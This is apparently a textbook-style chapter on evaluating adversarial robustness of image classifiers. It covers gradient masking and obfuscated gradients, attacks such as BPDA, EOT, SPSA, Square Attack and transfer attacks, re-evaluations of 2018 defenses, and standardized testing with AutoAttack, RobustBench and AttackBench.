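Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They found that such gradients may be shattered, meaning missing or wrong; stochastic, meaning different on every run; or vanishing or exploding, meaning far too small or too large after a long computation.

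### Shattered gradients: a stand-in on the backward pass

Gradients usually shatter because the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Numerical error can have the same effect, for example when cross-entropy saturates on a very confident model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in undefended ballot-reading classifiers.

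Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues (2018), replaces each color value x with a row of l zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Any value between 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Write the whole model as f(s(x)), where s is the troublesome step and f is the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the gradient is the transposed matrix of s's derivatives, J_s(x), times the gradient of f at s(x). BPDA keeps the second factor and replaces the first with the derivatives of a smooth function ŝ that approximates s:

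$$\nabla_x f(s(x)) \approx J_{\hat s}(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(s(x))$$

The attack still runs the real s on the forward pass, so it tests every candidate image on the real defense. If s barely changes the image, as with rounding or mild compression, ŝ can return its input. J is then the identity matrix, and the attack uses the gradient of f at s(x). In the one-input model this gradient is 2, so PGD lowers x and soon reaches 0.44.

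For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the real encoding. The paper prints this as rounding down, which would give ten zeros. The slope is 1 at each of the six levels below the pixel's value.

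Buckman and colleagues had designed their own attack for these discrete inputs. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding but without adversarial training to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at about half that ε and to 0% at the full ε. With adversarial training added, the network's accuracy under attack had appeared to be 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 47%, so the encoding made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

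The approximate gradient makes each step less accurate, and BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well is usually a mistake, because the attack then searches for images that fool a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that this shortcut was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against another defense, PixelDefend.

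### Stochastic gradients: an average over the defense's randomness

Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. The defense scales a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a black 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A perturbation that works for one combination may fail for another, and the gradient changes with each new combination.

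Taking more PGD steps does not necessarily help. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is −1 in three draws out of four and +5 in the fourth. The average is +0.5, so the attack should raise the pixel. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so with one draw per step it lowers the pixel three times out of four. The attack has to average the draws before taking the sign. With 100 draws per step, the average has the right sign about 98% of the time.

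This is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The attack maximizes the expected loss over the random transformation t, and estimates the gradient from k draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

Xie and colleagues tested their defense against an attack on 21 fixed combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a much larger number as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues judged that the perturbations had overfitted to the 21 combinations. They drew new combinations throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031.

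A randomized model may be right on one run and wrong on the next, so the evaluator has to define what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, a rule that favors the defense.

Averaging also defeated stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off random neurons inside the network. Dhillon and colleagues (2018), who proposed it, had tested it only with single gradient steps. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 0%. Attacks on some defenses need far more draws. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used 100 against a defense whose loss surface was full of random spikes.

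### Vanishing and exploding gradients: a change of variables

Some defenses run a long computation on the image before classifying it. The gradient through that computation is a product with one factor for each step. If each of a hundred steps contributes a factor of 0.8, the gradient shrinks to about 2 × 10^−10 of its size. With factors of 1.2, it grows about 80 million times larger.

Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018), for example, uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defense uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and then classifies G(z). The hope is that the generator cannot reproduce an adversarial perturbation, so the search removes it.

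Let g be the whole cleaning procedure. A change of variables writes the attacked image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the procedure leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\text{for all } z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

The attacker can now search over z with the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not pass through the long computation. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues minimized

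$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to x. The attack succeeded on every image. On average it needed a distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defense.

These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they failed against the real one. Its search is imprecise, so even when given G(z) it returns a slightly different image, and that small shift removes the adversarial effect. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which reduced the real defense's accuracy to 55%. The remaining accuracy thus comes from errors in the search rather than from the principle behind the defense.

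### SPSA line by line

BPDA and a change of variables both require the evaluator to work out which part of the defense spoils the gradient. An attack that needs only the model's outputs avoids this work. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, a general optimization method from 1992. They minimized the margin m, with a small distance δ, a step size α and n random directions per iteration. From the current image x_t, one iteration runs as follows:

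1. Draw n directions v_1, …, v_n. Each is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, compute the margin at x_t + δv_i and at x_t − δv_i.
3. Turn each pair into an estimate of the gradient, g_i = v_i · [m(x_t + δv_i) − m(x_t − δv_i)] / (2δ).
4. Average the n estimates and move α times the average in the opposite direction, to lower the margin.
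5. Project the result back into the perturbation set.

The fraction in the third line is the slope of the margin along v_i. Suppose the margin is 3x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (3, −1). Along v = (1, 1) the slope is 2, which gives the estimate (2, 2). Along v = (1, −1) the slope is 4, which gives (4, −4). Neither estimate equals the gradient, but their average does. The opposite directions, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two estimates.

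When an image has thousands of pixel values, any single gradient estimate is mostly noise, because each entry combines one pixel's slope with the slopes of all the others under random signs. Averaging n estimates reduces the noise by a factor of √n, or about 90 for the 8,192 directions that Uesato and colleagues used. Each direction takes two evaluations, so 100 iterations need about 1.6 million evaluations per image, while PGD needs 100 gradients. Many of their attacks, however, succeeded in under ten iterations. On 100 ImageNet pictures, SPSA reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to 29% with 256 directions, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

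SPSA can succeed where the true gradient is useless because it compares two points a finite distance apart. In the rounding model with δ = 0.1, the points 0.66 and 0.46 round to 0.7 and 0.5, the margins differ by 0.4, and the estimated slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which is correct. With δ = 0.001, both points round to 0.6 and the estimate is zero. Masking can therefore affect SPSA too if δ is too small relative to the flat stretches in the loss.

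### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without a gradient estimate altogether. Their attack is a random search that changes one square of the image at a time. For the ℓ∞ ball it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with every color channel shifted by +ε or −ε. It then repeats three operations:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
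2. For each color channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Compute the margin, and keep the change only if the margin has fallen.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If they initially cover 5% of a 32-by-32 image, they start 7 pixels wide and are one pixel wide after 2,000 of 10,000 iterations. The shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters operate on small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

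Square Attack only compares margins, so small or misleading gradients do not affect it. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, at an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one start, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with 100. One run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a single PGD run reduced accuracy to 70.6% and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%. But PGD was stronger on the CIFAR-10 version of the same defense, where 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 7.2% for Square Attack, so a gradient-free attack supplements PGD rather than replacing it.

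*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs even less information because it uses only the model's predicted class, not its scores. The attack broke defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by saturating the network's outputs.

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target. The gradient comes from the surrogate, so masking in the target does not affect it. Papernot and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, using a surrogate trained on the labels that the network returned for chosen inputs. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM fooled the network on 10.12% of images when computed on the network itself and on 38.54% when computed on the surrogate.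 Training with ε = 0.3 instead reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. The larger training perturbations therefore removed most of this weakness, at least as measured by FGSM.

A transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate has different weaknesses from the target. In 2017, Liao and colleagues won a competition for defenses with the high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before the classifier sees it. It withstood more than 100 attacks from competitors who did not know the defense. Its inventors also ran a "white-box" test, but they computed the perturbations on the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test, accuracy was 75%, about the same as on unaltered images. But the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with unmasked gradients, which the original test had not used. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser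 and classifier as one model and ran PGD on the whole, accuracy fell to 0%.

Later work has not produced a reliable rule for choosing a surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that a robust target's gradients resemble a robust surrogate's more than an ordinary surrogate's. Adding a robust surrogate helped, but the best such attack succeeded on only 12.5% of images against the strongest defense. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate, and ran nine attacks from each. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

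Since nobody can test every surrogate, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using at least three, including one very similar to the target and one very different from it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a convenient surrogate and the common budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, can together produce high success rates that overstate how well an attack transfers in general.

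### Two re-evaluations in 2018

In early 2018, two groups independently applied these methods to published defenses. Uesato and colleagues reproduced the strongest attack from each original paper, then ran their own on 1,000 random test images, though they could test only 100 for PixelDefend. PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of natural images to adjust an image's pixels and make it more probable under that model, which causes vanishing gradients.

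| Defense | Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole model |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | PGD with a new random draw at each step |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |

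In the terms of the same paper, PixelDefend's obscurity to the original attack was at least 65 percentage points, and the denoiser's was 75.

Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each one under the limits its inventors had set, using between 100 and 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, they attempted the harder task of making the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

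| Defense | Dataset | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
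| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as fully broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The seven include local intrinsic dimensionality, which its inventors intended as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. The table gives the accuracy of each defense on its own, although the papers on thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were as robust as claimed, but the claim for cascade adversarial training was modest.

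The two groups' results on PixelDefend support each other. One group replaced the defense's gradient with that of the identity function and got 9%, while the other used no gradient and got just under 10%. The ICLR sample is better evidence about defenses in general than the sample used by Uesato and colleagues, who deliberately picked defenses they suspected of hiding errors, but it covers only one conference in one year.

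### A network that SPSA did not break

Uesato and colleagues also tested a defense they did not suspect. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images, as Mądry and colleagues had, and attacked it at 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

If the network had masked its gradients as PixelDefend does, SPSA should have found many errors that PGD missed. The result is good evidence against masking of that kind, and Uesato and colleagues took it as further support for the view that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks. But they called it "far from conclusive", and it does not show that 47% is the true robust accuracy. SPSA also follows a slope, which it estimates, so a poor local maximum can stop both attacks. Later attacks lowered the accuracy of a similar network by about three points. The result also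 does not extend to other perturbation sets. The MNIST network had also trained on PGD images, but on a third of the test images Square Attack found errors in the ℓ2 ball that 100 restarts of PGD had missed.

### Five warning signs

Running every attack on every model is expensive, so Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can begin with the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum.
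- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. If having the gradients makes an attack worse, the gradients are misleading.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one of a different class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. An attack that cannot match 100,000 or so blind guesses is getting no help from its gradients.
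- A larger perturbation set does not bring more successes. The larger ball contains the smaller one, and a much larger ball should contain many more adversarial examples.

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 is enough to test for the third sign, because it lets an adversary turn every image into the same uniform gray. The model must then give every image the same answer, which is right for at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. If accuracy under an attack at this limit is higher, the attack has missed adversarial examples that are easy to construct.

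Two of the 2018 defenses had shown signs of misleading gradients in their own papers. Adversarial examples made on a standard adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The Defense-GAN paper reported that a white-box attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled its most vulnerable model on only 30% of images.

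Any of these five signs shows that the gradient attack is missing errors. Finding none of them is much weaker evidence that the attack is reliable, and Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Many later papers still treated the list as a sufficient test.

### A defense that passed all five

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This method adds fresh random noise to the network's weights on every run and learns the noise's strength during training. Rakin and colleagues (2019), who introduced it, had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

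Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, all with adversarial training, and attacked them at 4/255 with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attacks on the noisy network with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step:

| Network | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| With noise | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

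The noise seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but under PGD with EOT the noisy network is more than six points worse than the one without noise. DeiT-S, a transformer, showed the same pattern on all 1,000 classes. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 27.24% without noise and 31.07% with noise, but with noise it fell to 25.90% when the attack averaged five gradients.

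The table also suggests that the checklist failed because its five signs compare one result with another, so they can miss a defense that makes every gradient attack somewhat weaker. PGD still beats FGSM on the noisy network, as it should, because the noise weakens both attacks without stopping either. Popovic and colleagues took the checklist results from the inventors' report and did not rerun the checks. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list but warn that it may still miss some cases.

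Recent papers still rely on such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) verifies three properties to argue that its new defense does not obfuscate gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, infers from the failure of transfer attacks that the detector's gradients are informative, and also reports that stronger gradient attacks had steadily larger effects. The inference from transfer attacks is weak, because they often fail for reasons unrelated to the target's gradients. The study did not try attacks that query the model.

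*DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient directly. Along ten random directions, it compares the slope the gradient predicts with the slope between two nearby points, as in SPSA. It also checks that the gradient is neither tiny nor huge. These checks can expose a wrong gradient, but they miss one that is correct at the image and misleading a short distance away, as on the sharply curved network that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

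*Keep It Real* (2025) replaces the gradient with random noise and runs the attack again. On one defense based on image compression, noise worked about as well as the real gradient, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing to the attack. An evaluator can run this test without knowing which part of the defense makes the gradient uninformative.

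## Combining several attacks into a standard test

Two attacks often fool a model on different images, so an evaluator who runs both should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 35 of the 90 and attack B on 40, including 30 on which A also succeeds. Accuracy is 55% under A and 50% under B. Together, they fool the model on 35 + 40 − 30 = 45 images, so its accuracy under the pair is 45%.

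An evaluator who reported only the stronger attack's 50% would count five images as safe despite having an adversarial example for each. The combined accuracy can't be calculated from the two separate scores. It would be 50% if B had fooled the model on every image that A did, and 15% if the two attacks had fooled it on entirely different images. The evaluator therefore has to record the outcome for each image, not just a percentage for each attack.

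For n test images and attacks A_1 to A_k, the combined surrogate risk is

$$R_{\text{sur}}(\theta, A_1,\dots,A_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{a}\; L\big(f_\theta(A_a(\theta,x_i,y_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum is inside the average, like the supremum in the definition of adversarial risk. Adding another attack can raise this lower bound on the adversarial risk, just as more restarts can, but never reduce it.

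### The four parts of AutoAttack

The most widely used combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 in the same paper as Auto-PGD. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

| Attack | Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 steps | Quickly removes the images that are easy to attack |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Works whatever the scale of the logits, and tries classes other than the runner-up |
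| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Looks for the smallest perturbation instead of the highest loss |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | Uses no gradients |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. They include every wrong class for CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 wrong classes for ImageNet.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Since one successful attack is enough to count an image as misclassified, the order hardly affects the final score, but running the fastest attack first saves time. The evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε, and doesn't need to choose step sizes or other settings.

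Croce and Hein use a different version for models that behave randomly. This version averages 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step, and it keeps a Square Attack change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. It leaves out FAB, whose images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a small random change in the model can undo them. Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on these models. Maximizing it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, which makes the error more likely to recur on the next run.

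### AutoAttack on published defenses

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues (2019), which had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. They had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain some of the smallest differences, but it cannot explain the drop from 64.25% to zero for an MNIST defense by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019).

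In all nine tests of randomized defenses, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than ten percentage points in seven of them.

Results for five of the deterministic networks show how much the four attacks can differ:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
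| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

On the network by Wang and Zhang, targeted DLR and FAB were almost equally strong but fooled the model on partly different images, and accuracy under the combination was more than two points lower than under either alone. Square Attack was by far the strongest attack on the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose output jumps as the input changes, but by far the weakest on the one by Chan and colleagues. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack. Accuracy under it was never more than 12 points above accuracy under the best single attack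 on the same network, whereas the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

The new scores also changed the ranking of defenses. A 2019 defense by Zhang and Wang had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' older network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 36.64%, below the older network's 44.04%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. Their own results show that its limits matter. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

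### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Its maintainers generally accept only models whose gradients are not zero almost everywhere, that always give the same output for the same image, and that do not run an optimization loop while classifying. The last two conditions exclude defenses such as random resizing and Defense-GAN. The RobustBench documentation lists an exception for defenses with provable guarantees.

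These conditions don't guarantee that AutoAttack will evaluate a model's robustness accurately, so Croce and colleagues also mark entries whose evaluation may be unreliable and invite other researchers to attack them. The leaderboard ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, and lists accuracy under AutoAttack in a separate column.

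In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for perturbations of up to 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. The newest entries on the list were from 2024.

A different model would rank first if only AutoAttack were used. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network that removes small variations in its internal features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get past this operation lowered accuracy to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent gain. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse's accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%.

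Scores on ImageNet are lower, even though the usual ℓ∞ budget there is only 4/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten robust ImageNet models, using 1,000 images, in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). The highest score in this selected group was 53.9%, which is not the record for the dataset.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Researchers who propose an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but the comparison may be unfair if the new attack uses more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each a total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. The benchmark's software counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found, even if the attack would have returned its last one.

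They scored each attack over all perturbation sizes at once. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. These perturbations give a curve of accuracy against ε for an ideal combination of all the attacks. If ρ is accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which this best curve reaches zero, and S is the area under a curve up to ε₀, the optimality of attack a is

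$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose accuracy without an attack is 0.9 and the best curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 10. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 9 under its curve. If the area is 3 for the best curve and 4.5 for attack a, the optimality of attack a is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3) = 0.75. Cinà and colleagues average this score over several models.

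On five CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ball, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, ordinary Auto-PGD 97.5% and FGSM 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any of the balls tested, which supports combining attacks. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient before each step, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

The same attack could also score very differently depending on its implementation. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 ball, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its inventors' code but only 26% with the version in ART, a popular library. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ ball, the inventors' code scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the inventors' code uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version uses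 the DLR loss. But the two versions had similar scores on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not fully explain the gap.

Some of these gaps come from default settings that suit a different budget, but others come from errors. Several implementations crashed on certain inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises evaluators to check any ready-made attack before relying on it. AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent bad choices by the user, but they do not protect against a faulty implementation.

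An attack's optimality is measured only against the attacks in the comparison. If a model's gradients mislead all of them, the best curve will be too high, and an attack can score close to 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples.

### What AutoAttack costs

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They attacked four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images at 8/255. Three had ordinary adversarial training, and the fourth relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives accuracy and total running time after each attack for one of the three ordinary networks and for the fourth:

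| Attacks so far | Ordinary network: accuracy | Seconds | Obfuscated gradients: accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4% | 73 | 34.4% | 21 |
| With targeted DLR | 67.8% | 556 | 23.3% | 197 |
| With FAB | 67.8% | 1,257 | 23.3% | 362 |
| With Square Attack | 67.8% | 2,452 | 13.7% | 693 |

On the ordinary network, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the time and did not fool the model on any more images. The results for the other two ordinary networks were almost the same. Random starting points and gradient averaging typically changed the success rate by 0.1 points or less. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is not worthwhile for ordinary robust models.

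Leaving out attacks is risky because the evaluator may not know in advance which kind of model is being tested. Without Square Attack, the evaluation would have overstated the fourth network's accuracy by almost ten points. FAB found errors on at most one more image in 1,000 on each of the four networks, but it was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's network in 2020, so results from four networks are not enough to justify dropping it.

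An evaluator could save most of the running time by first trying the last two attacks on a random sample of the surviving images. Square Attack fooled the fourth network on about 40% of the images that had survived the other three attacks. A random sample of 50 of those images would almost certainly have shown that the network was less robust than the other three attacks indicated.

AutoAttack takes longer on more robust models because more images go through all four attacks. In the ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged 192 passes per image on a network whose accuracy fell to zero, and 6,691 on one that still had 67.8% accuracy. Larger networks also take more time per pass. Melis and colleagues needed about 100 minutes for a full run on 1,000 images with a large transformer. At that rate, the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 17 hours on the same graphics processor.

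### Whole robustness curves

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one perturbation budget, ε, but the ranking of two models can change with ε. Scionis and colleagues therefore propose ranking models by the whole curve of accuracy against ε. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. In the ℓ2 ball, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. In the ℓ∞ ball, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. However, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair in the ℓ∞ ball whose order reversed at a budget larger than the usual one.

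Repeating AutoAttack at many perturbation budgets takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues use attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful perturbation and cover every budget at once. They built their combinations step by step, each time giving more passes to the attack that raised average optimality the most relative to the passes it used. This produced three nested combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later without repeating any work. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13.

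At the usual budget in the ℓ∞ ball, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger. The combination with 12,000 passes matched or beat it on only five of the 13 test models and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average, despite using nearly twice as many passes as AutoAttack needed on any model. With 4,000 passes, the combination left accuracy at most 1.5 points higher than AutoAttack did. In the ℓ2 ball, however, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average.

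Scionis and colleagues also suggest that developers can reject a model early. More computation can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model cannot change the order. This reasoning assumes that the older model's curve is accurate, but that curve is only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's.

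Ranking networks by their whole curves can give a different order from the usual ranking. A network by Gowal and colleagues ranks third among the 20 CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 66.5% accuracy, but first by the area under its ℓ∞ curve. For ℓ2 perturbations, it ranks in the bottom half. A drawback of using the area is that it includes large perturbations, for which the original label may no longer be right. Bartoldson and colleagues had already found such images at 8/255.

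All the attacks in these combinations use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations cannot reliably evaluate models with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack has an advantage on those models because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Comparability and overfitting to the test

A fixed test lets readers compare defenses from different papers, because every model faces the same attacks with the same settings. It also prevents developers from running a weak attack, through carelessness or optimism, and reporting the result as robustness. RobustBench argues that evaluations designed for one defense take a lot of time and, by definition, cannot be standardized. It considers a standard test accurate in most cases, if the models meet its conditions.

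The leaderboard somewhat supports this view. Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 list, only four have a best known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score. All four add an unusual component to the network: two use MeanSparse, one contains a layer that solves a differential equation, and one is Xiao and colleagues' network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. But an unchanged score may only mean that nobody has tried an attack designed for that model.

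The main objection is that developers can fit a defense to a test they know in advance. They may do so unintentionally if they try many designs and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score. The maintainers cite this danger as a reason for accepting outside evaluations.

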